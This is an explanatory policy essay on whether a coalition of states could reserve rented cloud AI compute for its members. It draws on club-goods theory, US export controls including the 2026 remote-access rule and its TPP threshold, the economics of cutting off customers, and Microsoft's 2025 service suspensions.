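# Remote Cloud Compute as a Benefit Reserved for Coalition Members

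## Cloud compute, and what economists mean by a club good

Cloud compute is processing power in a data centre that a customer rents and uses over a network without holding the chips. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need very large amounts of it, and a handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips. A coalition of states with some control over those chips could try to let only firms based in member states rent computing power in its data centres. Economists use the term "club good" for something that a group shares while keeping others out, and they have worked out in some detail how large such a group should be and who should pay. How well cloud compute fits that theory depends on how customers rent and share the machines.

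### From the chip to the rented machine

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in a neural network. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images. The H100, a data-centre GPU from the chip designer NVIDIA, has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that it learns, fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, which is too much for one H100. Operators therefore wire chips together into a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for any amount of compute that works as a single system. Messages between distant chips cause delays, so a cluster usually stands in one data centre, a building that supplies the machines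 with power, cooling and network connections. The chips alone in a cluster of 10,000 H100s can draw 7 megawatts.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers train and run advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and that the upfront cost is the main reason they so often rent. Some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. Those who rent usually use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which gives the customer raw machines and lets it decide what runs on them. The customer opens an account with the operator, the company that runs the data centre and decides who may log in. It then chooses the type and number of machines, uploads its own software and data, and downloads the results when the job ends. The hardware stays in the data centre, and the customer may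 be on another continent. An IaaS customer can build its own model, whereas a chatbot subscriber sends requests to a model that another company chose and controls.

Customers use rented machines either to train models or to run them. In training, a cluster works through a dataset and adjusts the model's parameters as it goes. Sastry and colleagues identify this as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model, and it may require thousands of chips to work in sync on one job for weeks. To run a finished model, which engineers also call inference, the developer loads copies of it onto chips, and each copy answers requests as they arrive. A single request takes little computing, but a popular service receives an enormous number of them, and copies in different buildings can share the work. A firm that wants to train a frontier model therefore usually needs a large block of chips in one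 place. A firm that only wants to run one is harder to exclude because it can combine capacity from several suppliers.

### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* calls a good rival if one person's consumption of it reduces what others can consume, which is true of rice but not of music. A good is excludable if someone can keep people from using it. Paul Samuelson built his theory of public goods on rivalry in 1954, and Richard Musgrave introduced excludability a few years later.

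Whether a good is excludable depends more on the cost of keeping people out than on whether it is possible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people can climb any fence, and land is excludable because its owner has a right to turn trespassers away that courts will enforce. Cars would stop being excludable if locks became too expensive or the police gave up on theft. Technology also changes which goods are excludable. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio, but digital broadcasting has made it practical to lock listeners out. So it makes sense to call a good excludable only when keeping people out is worth the cost to its provider.

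Together the two properties give a grid of four.

| | Rival | Not rival, or rival only when crowded |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good: a swimming pool |
| **Not excludable** | Common-pool good: fish in a shared lake | Public good: street lighting |

Writers disagree about how to define club goods. Many, including the historian of economics Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, describe them simply as non-rival. Specialists in the theory usually require a limited kind of rivalry called congestion, which means that people can share the good up to a point, after which each further user slows or displaces the rest. Roads and libraries, two of the examples in Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023), serve many people at once, much as national defence does, but a road slows down at rush hour. A pay-per-view broadcast shows why specialists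 make this distinction. The broadcaster can exclude people, yet one more viewer takes nothing from the others, so turning a viewer away is wasteful and the audience has no natural limit, whereas a swimming pool can hold only so many people. The stricter meaning suits compute better because machines also have limited capacity.

The common-pool cell also needs refining. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* reserves the term "common-pool resources" for those that a community can close to outsiders but not to its own members. It separates these from resources that nobody can be kept from using, such as fish in the open ocean. A compute coalition could create a common-pool resource by accident. If every member had an unlimited right to use the shared machines, the coalition would exclude outsiders but could not stop its own members from overusing the machines.

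Sastry and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to copy, and one user's copy takes nothing from another's. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them. This argument is sound for chips that are shipped to a buyer. When customers use chips over a network, the operator controls access with a log-in page, which is cheap to build but stops only the customers the operator knows to exclude.

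### Buchanan's clubs

The theory of clubs goes back to *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, a 1965 article by the American economist James Buchanan. Economists at the time had rigorous models of purely private and purely public goods but little for anything in between. Buchanan proposed a theory for working out how many people should share a good. The best group is one person or one family for a purely private good, and has no upper size limit for a purely public one. A swimming pool lies somewhere between. Each new family lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded, so the members do best to stop admitting families once the crowding outweighs the saving. Buchanan noticed that the best number also depends on economic circumstances. Prosperous communities have private pools, while communities on middle and low incomes organise shared ones.

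Marciano, who worked from Buchanan's unpublished papers and letters, stresses that these clubs were voluntary. Buchanan wanted to show that people will sometimes choose to pay for things they share, without a government to tax them. He thought this was most likely in small groups, where each person can see that his own conduct affects what the others do. That is encouraging for a coalition of a dozen states, which is a small group.

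A compute coalition also differs from Buchanan's model in how it treats outsiders. Buchanan's outsider is someone who has not paid, and who can either pay to join or start a second club with others. In the simplest models this is a good outcome, because everyone ends up in some club of the right size. A compute coalition may refuse an outsider who is willing to pay more than any member, and it would hope to prevent the excluded states from building a second club of their own.

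### Chip, chip-hour and pool

People use "compute" to mean at least three things, and club theory applies to some better than others. The simplest is a chip, a private good that one company owns, keeps locked away and can sell.

An hour on a reserved chip is also a private good, even though the customer doesn't own the chip. An operator with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours to rent out each day, and when one customer reserves an hour, no one else can use it, even if the customer leaves the chip idle. The operator also can't store unsold hours for the next day. An operator can split an NVIDIA H100 into as many as seven instances, each with 10 gigabytes of memory, but time on each instance is still a private good because its tenant has exclusive use of it.

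In a shared compute pool, by contrast, nobody has a chip of their own, and the operator assigns machines to jobs as the jobs come in. Suppose the same 1,000 chips serve members who each keep 30 busy on average. With 20 members, about 600 chips are in use, and a twenty-first member barely affects the others. With 33 members, the average is 990 chips, and almost any burst of demand leaves somebody waiting. As with the swimming pool, the operator can exclude people from the compute pool, and members can share it comfortably until it gets crowded.

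Only the pool fits club theory closely, because only there can one member use what another leaves idle. Tenants of reserved chips do benefit from sharing a large data centre, which spreads the cost of its building and power supply over all of them. Heim and colleagues count such economies of scale among the reasons for renting. But each tenant has sole use of its chips, so a coalition that hands out reserved chips is rationing a stock and can expect quarrels over shares.

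For the most part, coalition members can share chips more easily for running models than for training them. A long training run ties up a block of chips from start to finish, so no one else can use them during that time. Requests to finished models come in bursts from many users at different times of day, so a shared pool of chips can absorb them. Club theory is therefore a fairly good guide to a coalition that runs models for its members, but a looser one to a coalition that lends them clusters for training.

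### Export controls and the measure of a chip

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Companies need a licence to send these chips to China and certain other destinations. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the purpose as holding back China's military modernisation, since AI models trained on the chips can help improve weapons and surveillance systems. A law firm's client alert, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), describes a broader effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models, including civilian ones. The 2023 rule set a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for Macau and for Country Group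 D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. In January 2026, BIS relaxed this for some chips by moving exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The controls also apply to a buyer in a third country if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in a D:5 country. But all of these controls apply to the movement of goods. A Chinese company that rents chips in somebody else's data centre abroad can train the same model without buying or importing any hardware. BIS therefore introduced a separate control on renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule in force since 19 November 2026.

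BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values it works on. Only dense operations count, meaning those in which the chip carries out every multiplication. NVIDIA's specifications for the H100 list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. The dense figure is half that, about 989 trillion, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 when multiplied by 16. Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, for example, but its TPP is the same.

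Under the regulations, as published by CustomsMobile, the aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of each chip's TPP, so 1,000 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures speed and does not account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents those 1,000 chips for a year has the same TPP as one who rents them for a day, but can do 365 times as much computing.

### What a membership good requires

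Compute can serve as a benefit of membership only if someone can refuse it to outsiders. An operator can close an account in moments, but the coalition may not have legal authority over an operator that is a foreign company or keeps its machines in a state outside the coalition.

Refusing access also does little if the operator does not know who its customers are. A log-in identifies an account, but the account may belong to a reseller, or to a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in an excluded country. BIS has already faced this problem in licensing private companies' chip exports to China. According to the Federal Register text of the January 2026 policy, the company that receives the chips must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

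A firm that the coalition turns away may buy chips made at home, smuggle in foreign ones, or rent computing power from an operator in a state outside the coalition. An excluded firm loses the difference between the coalition's machines and its outside option, which is the best computing power it could get without the coalition. If that difference is small, membership is worth little.

Finally, members must get enough compute for themselves. The January 2026 policy also contains a national version of this condition. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, and the seller must not divert manufacturing capacity from American orders. For a coalition, this condition is in tension with the previous one, because each additional state that joins leaves outsiders with fewer places to rent but also adds users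 to the same machines, unless it brings its own data centres.

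## What a cloud provider can withhold, and what that costs members

To reserve compute for its members, a coalition has to turn some customers away and sometimes drop existing ones, and either step costs somebody money. If a good counts as excludable only when keeping people out is worth the expense, then excludability is a matter of degree. It depends on how much an operator gives up when it refuses, limits or ends a customer's access, and on how long that takes.

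A cloud provider can cut off a customer quickly and with little effort. Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip also controls its network connection and power supply, and could unplug it as a last resort. In practice, providers revoke accounts in software, which Heim and colleagues rate as highly feasible and already common. Milder options include stopping a single job, slowing a customer down or reducing the number of chips it can use. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, providers could not block one particular model and leave the customer's other work alone, because they would have had to look at the customer's code or data to recognise the model.

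The larger cost is lost business. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 90 days at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The contract covers 2.16 million chip-hours and is worth $4.32 million. If the operator ends it on day 60, 720,000 chip-hours remain. If the chips stand idle for the rest of the period, the operator loses $1.44 million, before any refund or damages. Exclusion costs the operator least when compute is scarce, because an operator with a queue of other customers can fill the gap within days and loses very little.

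Some operators have no queue of other customers, because they built their data centres for the customers a government now wants to exclude. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relayed reports that, about two weeks after the US remote-access rule took effect, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their NVIDIA chips and banks had paused loans for related projects. A coalition that wants these operators to cooperate may have to find them new customers or compensate them.

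Legal restrictions on access can also take months to apply, although a provider can cut off a customer in minutes. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that data centres already serving the customers covered by the rule have 90 days from its start, until the middle of February 2027, to get a licence.

### Selling a chip and renting one

A government worried about who uses advanced chips can control their sale, their rental or both. Sale and rental differ in what the supplier can still do after the deal.

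| | Chip sold abroad | Chip rented over a network |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier take it back? | No | Yes, at any time |
| Can the supplier see how much the customer uses it? | No | Yes, from billing records |
| Who chooses where it stands? | The buyer, after the first delivery | The operator |
| Can the customer pass it on? | Yes, by reselling the chip | Only by subletting hours, while the account is open |
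| What does the customer keep afterwards? | The chip, for its working life | The results it has copied out |

Most of this comparison comes from *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment that Heim and Egan (2023) sent to BIS. They argue that export controls on chips are blunt because a government decides once, at the border, and has little say after that. A handful of advanced chips in China would not matter much on their own, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud provider that rents out the same chips can track how much each customer uses.

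The table slightly understates the leverage chip sellers have. A seller can't recover a delivered chip, but the buyer usually wants more chips later. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, sellers have told neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, that they will get no GPUs if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. That threat can work on a neocloud that is still growing, but not on one that already has all the chips it needs. Heim and Egan add that a government can sanction a buyer who breaks the terms of a sale, and that engineers may one day build usage restrictions into the chip itself, though in 2023 this was still at the research stage.

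The table also makes operators' position look slightly stronger than it is. Billing records show the size of a project but not who is behind the account, and a tenant can sublet its hours to a firm that the operator would have refused. Even then, the operator is better placed than a chip seller. Closing the tenant's account cuts off every subtenant at once, including the honest ones, whereas undoing a chain of resales requires tracing each chip.

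### The argument for control through renting

Governments often regulate people through the companies that serve them. Banks have to identify their clients, and airlines have to refuse certain passengers. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud operators do the same for AI, and their case amounts to an argument that renting out compute leaves more control than selling it.

The data centres that frontier models need are so large and expensive that many developers rent computing power instead of building their own. The cloud operator keeps possession of the machines throughout. It already counts chip-hours for billing, so it can tell heavy users from light ones. It can then end a heavy user's access at any time, whereas a chip exporter can withhold chips only before selling them.

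The claim about scale is sound for frontier models but weaker for specialised ones. Sastry and colleagues give military AI as a case in which a small amount of compute could still do serious harm. The claim about renting fits many developers but not some of the largest, which own their data centres and so have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to these companies, but self-reporting is a weaker check than reporting by a supplier. A coalition faces a harder version of this problem, because rental controls cannot reach an outsider with enough chips of its own.

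The argument also holds only if the operator is willing to act and the customer has nowhere else to go. Heim and Egan advised against a general ban on renting to China because they expected it to send customers to less regulated states and encourage China to build its own industry. They instead wanted operators to check the identity of heavy users and refuse those on government lists of dangerous entities. The United States could widen the restrictions later if a serious risk appeared, since operators can end access quickly. The US government has since gone much further, with a rule that covers any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country.

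Their advice to wait depends on a late cut-off still being useful, and for a customer that is training a model this is doubtful.

### A cut-off on day 60

Suppose the customer with 1,000 chips is training a model with 70 billion parameters. By day 60 it has used 1.44 million of its 2.16 million chip-hours and finished two thirds of the work. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model along with everything needed to resume. A checkpoint of this model is roughly a terabyte, including the extra values that training software commonly keeps for each parameter. The customer can download it in about 13 minutes on a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

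If the operator closes the account after the download, it gets its chips back and can withhold further computing time, but it can't take back the checkpoint, which is easy to copy. To finish training, the customer needs another 720,000 chip-hours from a different operator, which is 500 chips for 60 days. It can also stop early and use the model it has, which is probably worth more than two thirds as much as the finished one because training usually brings its largest improvements early.

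The cut-off still leaves the customer with much less computing than a sale would have. If the customer had bought the 1,000 chips and run them for five years, it would have had 43.8 million chip-hours. As a tenant it got 1.44 million, about 3 per cent of that.

Whether the advice to wait works depends on when the danger becomes visible. If a government learns what a new kind of model can do only after someone has finished training it, a foreign customer may have finished one too. Heim and Egan expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first and report their safety tests to the government, which could then close off access before anyone else caught up. That works as long as the American lead is longer than a training run, which is 90 days in this example. If the lead is shorter, a coalition has to refuse the customer at the start.

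An operator that cuts off access without warning can deprive a customer of its model as well as future computing hours, if the customer's only checkpoints are in the operator's storage. But copies are cheap to store and a competent developer keeps some elsewhere, so a coalition can expect this to work only against careless developers.

By contrast, a customer that rents chips to run a finished model has to stop its service when the account closes, and its users notice immediately. But it may recover sooner, because it can combine new capacity from several suppliers.

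### Two suspensions by Microsoft

Cloud companies have cut off large customers before. Two well-documented cases from 2025 show how a suspension unfolds, though neither involved AI training.

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in India that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025), and this was the main reason the European Union included Nayara in its sanctions of 18 July 2025. Microsoft then stopped serving the company. Reports differ on the day, but sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* placed it on a Tuesday, apparently 22 July. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data even though it had paid for its licences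 in full. It turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, and petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law.

The court issued a notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara said that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* reports that the company withdrew its petition. The court left Nayara free to return if the trouble recurred. Microsoft was also talking to the European Union about how to continue the services, according to Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025), so it is unclear whether the court case led Microsoft to restore them.

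The suspension lasted about a week, and its economic effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions. Nayara cut back its refining, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A prospective member of a compute coalition would probably care more that an American company applied European sanctions to a customer in India, a country that had no say in them.

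The second case concerned the Israeli military. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, saying its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for Israel continued. The press reports had in effect given the unit advance notice. According to the *Guardian*, the unit moved the recordings out in early August, within days of the first report and some seven weeks before the cut-off.

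Microsoft imposed that suspension to enforce its own terms, without an order from any government. Heim and colleagues see such enforcement as one of the roles of operators. It adds another source of risk for customers, because a company can change its terms, or come under pressure from its staff and the public, without any change in the law.

### How much the risk takes off the value

A member will value access less if it can lose that access in a dispute. Suppose access is worth 100 a year to a member, received at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. If the member were sure to keep it forever, that access would be worth 100 divided by 0.05, or 2,000, today.

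If the member also faces a 10 per cent chance each year of losing access for good, it has a 90 per cent chance of still having access after one year, 81 per cent after two and only 35 per cent after ten. With a yearly benefit *v*, an interest rate *r* and a yearly risk *p*, the value today is *v*(1 − *p*)/(*r* + *p*). For a benefit of 100 and an interest rate of 5 per cent, that is 90/0.15, or 600, compared with 2,000 without the risk. The risk therefore removes 70 per cent of the value, and much smaller risks also reduce it noticeably.

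| Yearly risk of permanent loss | Value today | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | None |
| 1% | 1,650 | 18% |
| 2% | 1,400 | 30% |
| 5% | 950 | 53% |
| 10% | 600 | 70% |

The size of the reduction depends on how far ahead the member looks. Over ten years with no interest, the same 10 per cent risk lowers the total from 1,000 to 586. A government deciding whether to build its own data centres would probably look further ahead than ten years.

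At the 10 per cent risk, a member that cares only about averages would do equally well with a secure domestic source worth 30 a year. A domestic chip programme or a rival supplier could therefore be clearly worse than the coalition's machines and still be attractive. Heim and Egan feared that a ban would push China to become independent, and a revocable benefit gives members a milder version of the same incentive. Heim and colleagues also note that new obligations for American operators could hurt their sales abroad, including to foreign governments.

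These figures assume that a member which loses access has no alternative. If it has one worth 60 a year, only the remaining 40 is at risk, and the total value at a 10 per cent risk is 1,440 instead of 600. The member then has less to lose, so the coalition has less leverage over it. Any threat that would keep members compliant also gives them a reason to arrange an alternative.

Short interruptions matter much less. A 10 per cent yearly chance of losing access for one month means an average loss of less than 1 a year, if the member loses only that month's compute. Nayara's complaint about its data suggests that the damage can go further. But even if a month without service did ten times as much harm, the average loss would be only about 8 a year. Revocable access is a poor benefit because the loss can be permanent, so members would benefit greatly from a believable promise to restore service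 after a dispute.

Nobody knows what the yearly risk would be in a real coalition. Two Microsoft cases are too few to base an estimate on, and in one of them the customer got its service back in about a week.

### Promises that limit the power to cut off

A coalition can reassure its members by limiting its own freedom to exclude them, most obviously with a notice period. Each day of notice gives the customer with 1,000 chips another 24,000 chip-hours. In the example, 30 days' notice on day 60 would let it finish the training run. The 90-day period in the US rule is as long as the entire rental, so an existing customer that began its run the day the rule took effect could finish it before its operator needed a licence.

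The coalition could keep more of its power by giving notice only for some uses. It might stop training immediately but give the customer 30 days to collect its data and move its running services elsewhere. That would have prevented most of what Nayara complained about. The customer would still leave with its latest checkpoint. The operator would also need to distinguish training from other work, which Heim and colleagues think is probably feasible for large jobs.

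Arbitration lets a member take its case to someone other than the state it is in dispute with. Its effect depends mostly on whether service continues during the case. If it does and the case takes 180 days, the customer gets 4.32 million chip-hours, twice the original rental. If service stops until the ruling, the coalition can still act fast, but a member that wins has lost half a year of service. Nayara got its services back without waiting for a ruling, but it could turn to an Indian court, which Microsoft could not easily ignore because it does business in India. A small member without that leverage over the operator would have to rely on the treaty.

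Compensation is discussed less often and may deserve more attention, because the coalition could still cut off a member at once but would then owe it money. In the example with a 10 per cent risk, a promise to pay 300, or three years' worth of access, on permanent loss raises the value of membership from 600 to 800. Restoring the full value of 2,000 would take a payment of 2,100. Having to pay would also discourage the coalition from excluding members over minor disputes. The payment would have to depend on the reason for exclusion, so that states were not paid for breaking the rules.

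Under shared control, no single state can order a cut-off. Suppose five states vote and three must agree. If a member has plainly broken the rules and each state is 80 per cent likely to vote for a cut-off, the motion passes 94 per cent of the time. If one state is pursuing a private grievance and each voter is only 20 per cent likely to go along, it passes 6 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule would protect members even better, but it would also block two thirds of the justified cut-offs. These figures treat the votes as independent, which makes the arrangement look better than it is, since allies tend to vote together and may depend on the same powerful state.

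Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control among their enforcement mechanisms, as a way to prevent risky training runs. If several parties must consent before a run can go ahead, any one of them can stop it. A member that fears being cut off would instead want a rule that several parties must consent before anyone can stop its work. A coalition that cares about both safety and reassuring its members would have to decide which rule applies to which kinds of work. It would also need a way to enforce its votes, because the operator keeps physical control of the machines and a host state could seize them regardless of what the members had decided.

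### Compute among the benefits offered to states

Proposals for international agreements on AI often include something to attract states that would otherwise stay out, usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three forms. Richer states can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power and data, widen access to finished AI systems, for example by releasing models openly, or hand over part of the money that AI earns. Reasons for sharing include economic development, a country's wish to control its own technology, and the diplomatic aims of the states that give.

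These benefits differ in how easily the giver can withdraw them. A state can stop future payments but rarely recovers past ones. A provider can end access to a chatbot or similar service immediately, leaving the recipient with little beyond the answers it already has. Nobody can recall an openly released model or a shipment of chips. Rented compute falls in between, because the recipient can build and keep its own models, but the operator decides whether it may build the next one. A country that mainly wants economic growth may be content with that, but one that wants to control its own technology will prefer the chips.

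*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify states whose regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Certified states would refuse imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to them. A coalition could withhold rented compute from uncertified states as well. Its members would still risk exclusion, but mostly for failing to meet published standards. A government has some control over that risk, so it should reduce the value of membership less than the risk of falling out with an ally does.

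Many of these agreements would also restrict what members do with the compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, finds that most of them regulate models above some threshold of training compute, measured in total operations. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Some proposals would allow training above a threshold only in a joint international laboratory. One of these sets the threshold at 10²⁴ operations, and another, a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, sets it at 10²³.

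Even a modest rental passes these limits quickly. If the 1,000 chips are H100s and reach 40 per cent of their top dense speed at 16 bits, they perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. They pass Bilge's limit on day 3 and the higher one on day 30. A member of such an agreement could not simply train a large model, and would use more of its compute to run models and train small ones. A cut-off would immediately affect a member that depends on rented machines to run its services.

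## The legal power to refuse remote access

An operator can close an account on its own authority, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit. But a coalition also needs operators to turn away customers they would like to keep, which requires at least one member state to have a law that covers renting compute. The United States had no such law for most of the time it has restricted AI chips.

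### Why renting was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes, control the movement of goods, software and technology. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to a machine in Tokyo receives none of these, only the results of their own computing.

BIS adopted this view in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the regulations apply to a particular case. It concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud or a grid of linked computers was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. BIS treated software similarly. Letting a foreign user run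 a program on an American server did not count as exporting it, provided the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

This reading is reasonable for a law about goods, but it suits AI chips poorly. A chip is worth controlling only for the computing it does, and someone who rents it remotely gets all of that computing.

BIS came closer to controlling remote access in November 2023, when it added § 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence to send chips to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider that operates in a third country.

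In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that firms asked whether the 2023 requirement had been suspended too. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that the requirement remained fully in force wherever the receiving firm was located, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) notes that, until further notice, bona fide data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they had.

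The 2023 licence requirement was easy to avoid. A Chinese cloud company needed a licence to buy 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Japan, but a Japanese company could buy them without one and then rent all 1,000 to the same Chinese firm.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It faces a US criminal investigation over suspicions that it diverted NVIDIA chips to China. Sending chips to China without a licence would break US export law, but giving Chinese customers remote access to chips in Malaysia would not, according to Wiley Rein's account of the law before November 2026.

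### How § 744.24 works

BIS closed much of this gap with § 744.24, the core of the remote-access rule. It issued the rule as an "interim final" one, which took effect on publication but is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so parts of it may change. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual period of notice and comment. Following an executive order, BIS writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

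The new section still regulates the movement of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer these items if it knows that they will go to a data centre that rents out a large amount of computing power to certain customers. In the regulations, a reexport moves an item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country.

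Many of these chips have never been in the United States. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad with American technology under US export law. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule. US law can therefore apply to a Japanese operator that buys chips made in Taiwan. Operators also can't avoid US law by putting the chips into foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts foreign products with a small share of American content, but BIS has ruled out that exemption here.

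In the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A seller therefore gains little by not asking what a data centre is for. The rule separately requires exporters and data centres to check their customers.

These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Because the test is about ownership, it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but apparently not a French company's office in Shanghai. The licence requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so adding a reseller between the data centre and the Chinese firm doesn't remove it.

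The requirement applies only when a data centre provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds up the computing power across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. It is less clear whether BIS would also combine the computing power rented by unrelated customers, because its explanation refers to access for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. Suppose three unrelated Chinese firms each rent 300 H100s in the same building. Each has about 4.7 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have about 14.2 million, which is above it. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the method of aggregation key issues for public comment. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the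 machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest.

The most far-reaching provision covers changes after delivery. If a data centre later starts to provide this much computing power to D:5 customers, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. This applies even if the chips stay where they are, because a change of use within a country counts as a transfer. A law about moving hardware therefore comes close to regulating its rental to new customers.

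BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the access only for this purpose and that reporting requirements apply. The exception could be large, since Chinese online retailers and social media companies are likely customers for thousands of chips. It is also hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model without the operator noticing.

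BIS reviews licence applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. The rule therefore gives it the power to exclude D:5 customers but leaves open how often it will. This helps a government that wants to bargain over access, but an operator can't know in advance whether it may serve a particular customer.

Operators that already served such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

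### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or 379 chips that are twice as fast. The example customer in the previous section, with 1,000 H100s, would be well over it.

Dividing the threshold of 12 million by the bit length, 16, gives a speed of 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Training rarely gets near that speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster does 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

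| Training | Operations | Compared with the threshold cluster's 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | About one seventh |
| Threshold cluster, 90 days | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Threshold cluster, one year | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | About 4 times |
| Largest Llama 3.1 model (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 16 times |

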